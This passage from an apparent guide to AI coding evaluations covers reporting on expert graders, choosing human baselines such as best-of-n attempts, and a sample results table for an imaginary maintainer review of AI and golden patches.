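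The guide covers automated evaluations and defers assessments that need domain experts, but its advice on automatic grading applies to FrontierCode. Evaluators should compare automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample, and be careful not to measure what is easy to score automatically instead of what they care about.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful checklist for reporting on expert graders. It was written for reports on whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but most of it applies to other fields. According to the checklist, a report should describe any expert graders and how they worked, and state how well they agreed. For any human baseline, it should explain how the evaluators recruited and motivated participants, and how the human test differed from the AI one. The checklist has no item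 for how often graders approve work already known to be good or bad. Agreement between graders can't replace that measurement, because graders who share a bias agree with one another.

Researchers agree less about which humans to use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. This sample suits a test of general abilities, but most of these adults could not fix a bug in scikit-learn.

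*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, uses 24 experienced researchers. The evaluators first paid each researcher to read about the field for four to 16 hours. At least two researchers then attempted each task, with the same limits on time and computing power and the same AI model to write their code. The baseline for each task is the best human attempt.

When the human baseline is the best attempt, it gets harder to beat as more people try. If experts' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two is on average 5.6 points above the mean, and the best of three is 8.5 points above it. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and the average score as well as the best. A report that uses golden patches should ideally also include a sample of people's first attempts at the same tasks.

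### A sample results table

An evaluator can fit the main results on half a page. The figures below are for an imaginary study in which ten maintainers reviewed 200 AI patches, 100 golden patches and 60 patches with planted faults, without knowing which were which:

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw score (68 of 200 AI patches approved) | 34% | 28–41% |
| Re-approval rate (68 of 100 golden patches approved) | 68% | 58–76% |
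| Normalized score | 50% | 38–62% |
| False approval rate (6 of 60 faulty patches approved) | 10% | 5–20% |
| Acceptable AI work relative to golden patches, corrected for false approvals | 41% | 26–57% |

| Main reason for rejection | AI patches | Golden patches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Core functionality | 40 | 5 |
| Broken code elsewhere | 14 | 2 |
| Code quality | 66 | 22 |
| Other | 12 | 3 |
| All rejections | 132 | 32 |

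The intervals for the normalized and corrected scores include the uncertainty in the rates used to calculate them. They are still too narrow if the ten maintainers differ much in strictness, so the evaluator should also publish each maintainer's approval rates.

Readers can use the reasons for rejection to answer questions other than whether a project would merge the code. Someone who cares only about working software can count just the patches that maintainers rejected mainly for a functional fault, which are 54 of the 200 AI patches and seven of the 100 golden ones. The other 73% of AI patches and 93% of golden patches pass by this measure, so the AI system does 78% as well as the merged human work, compared with 50% when maintainers also judge code quality.
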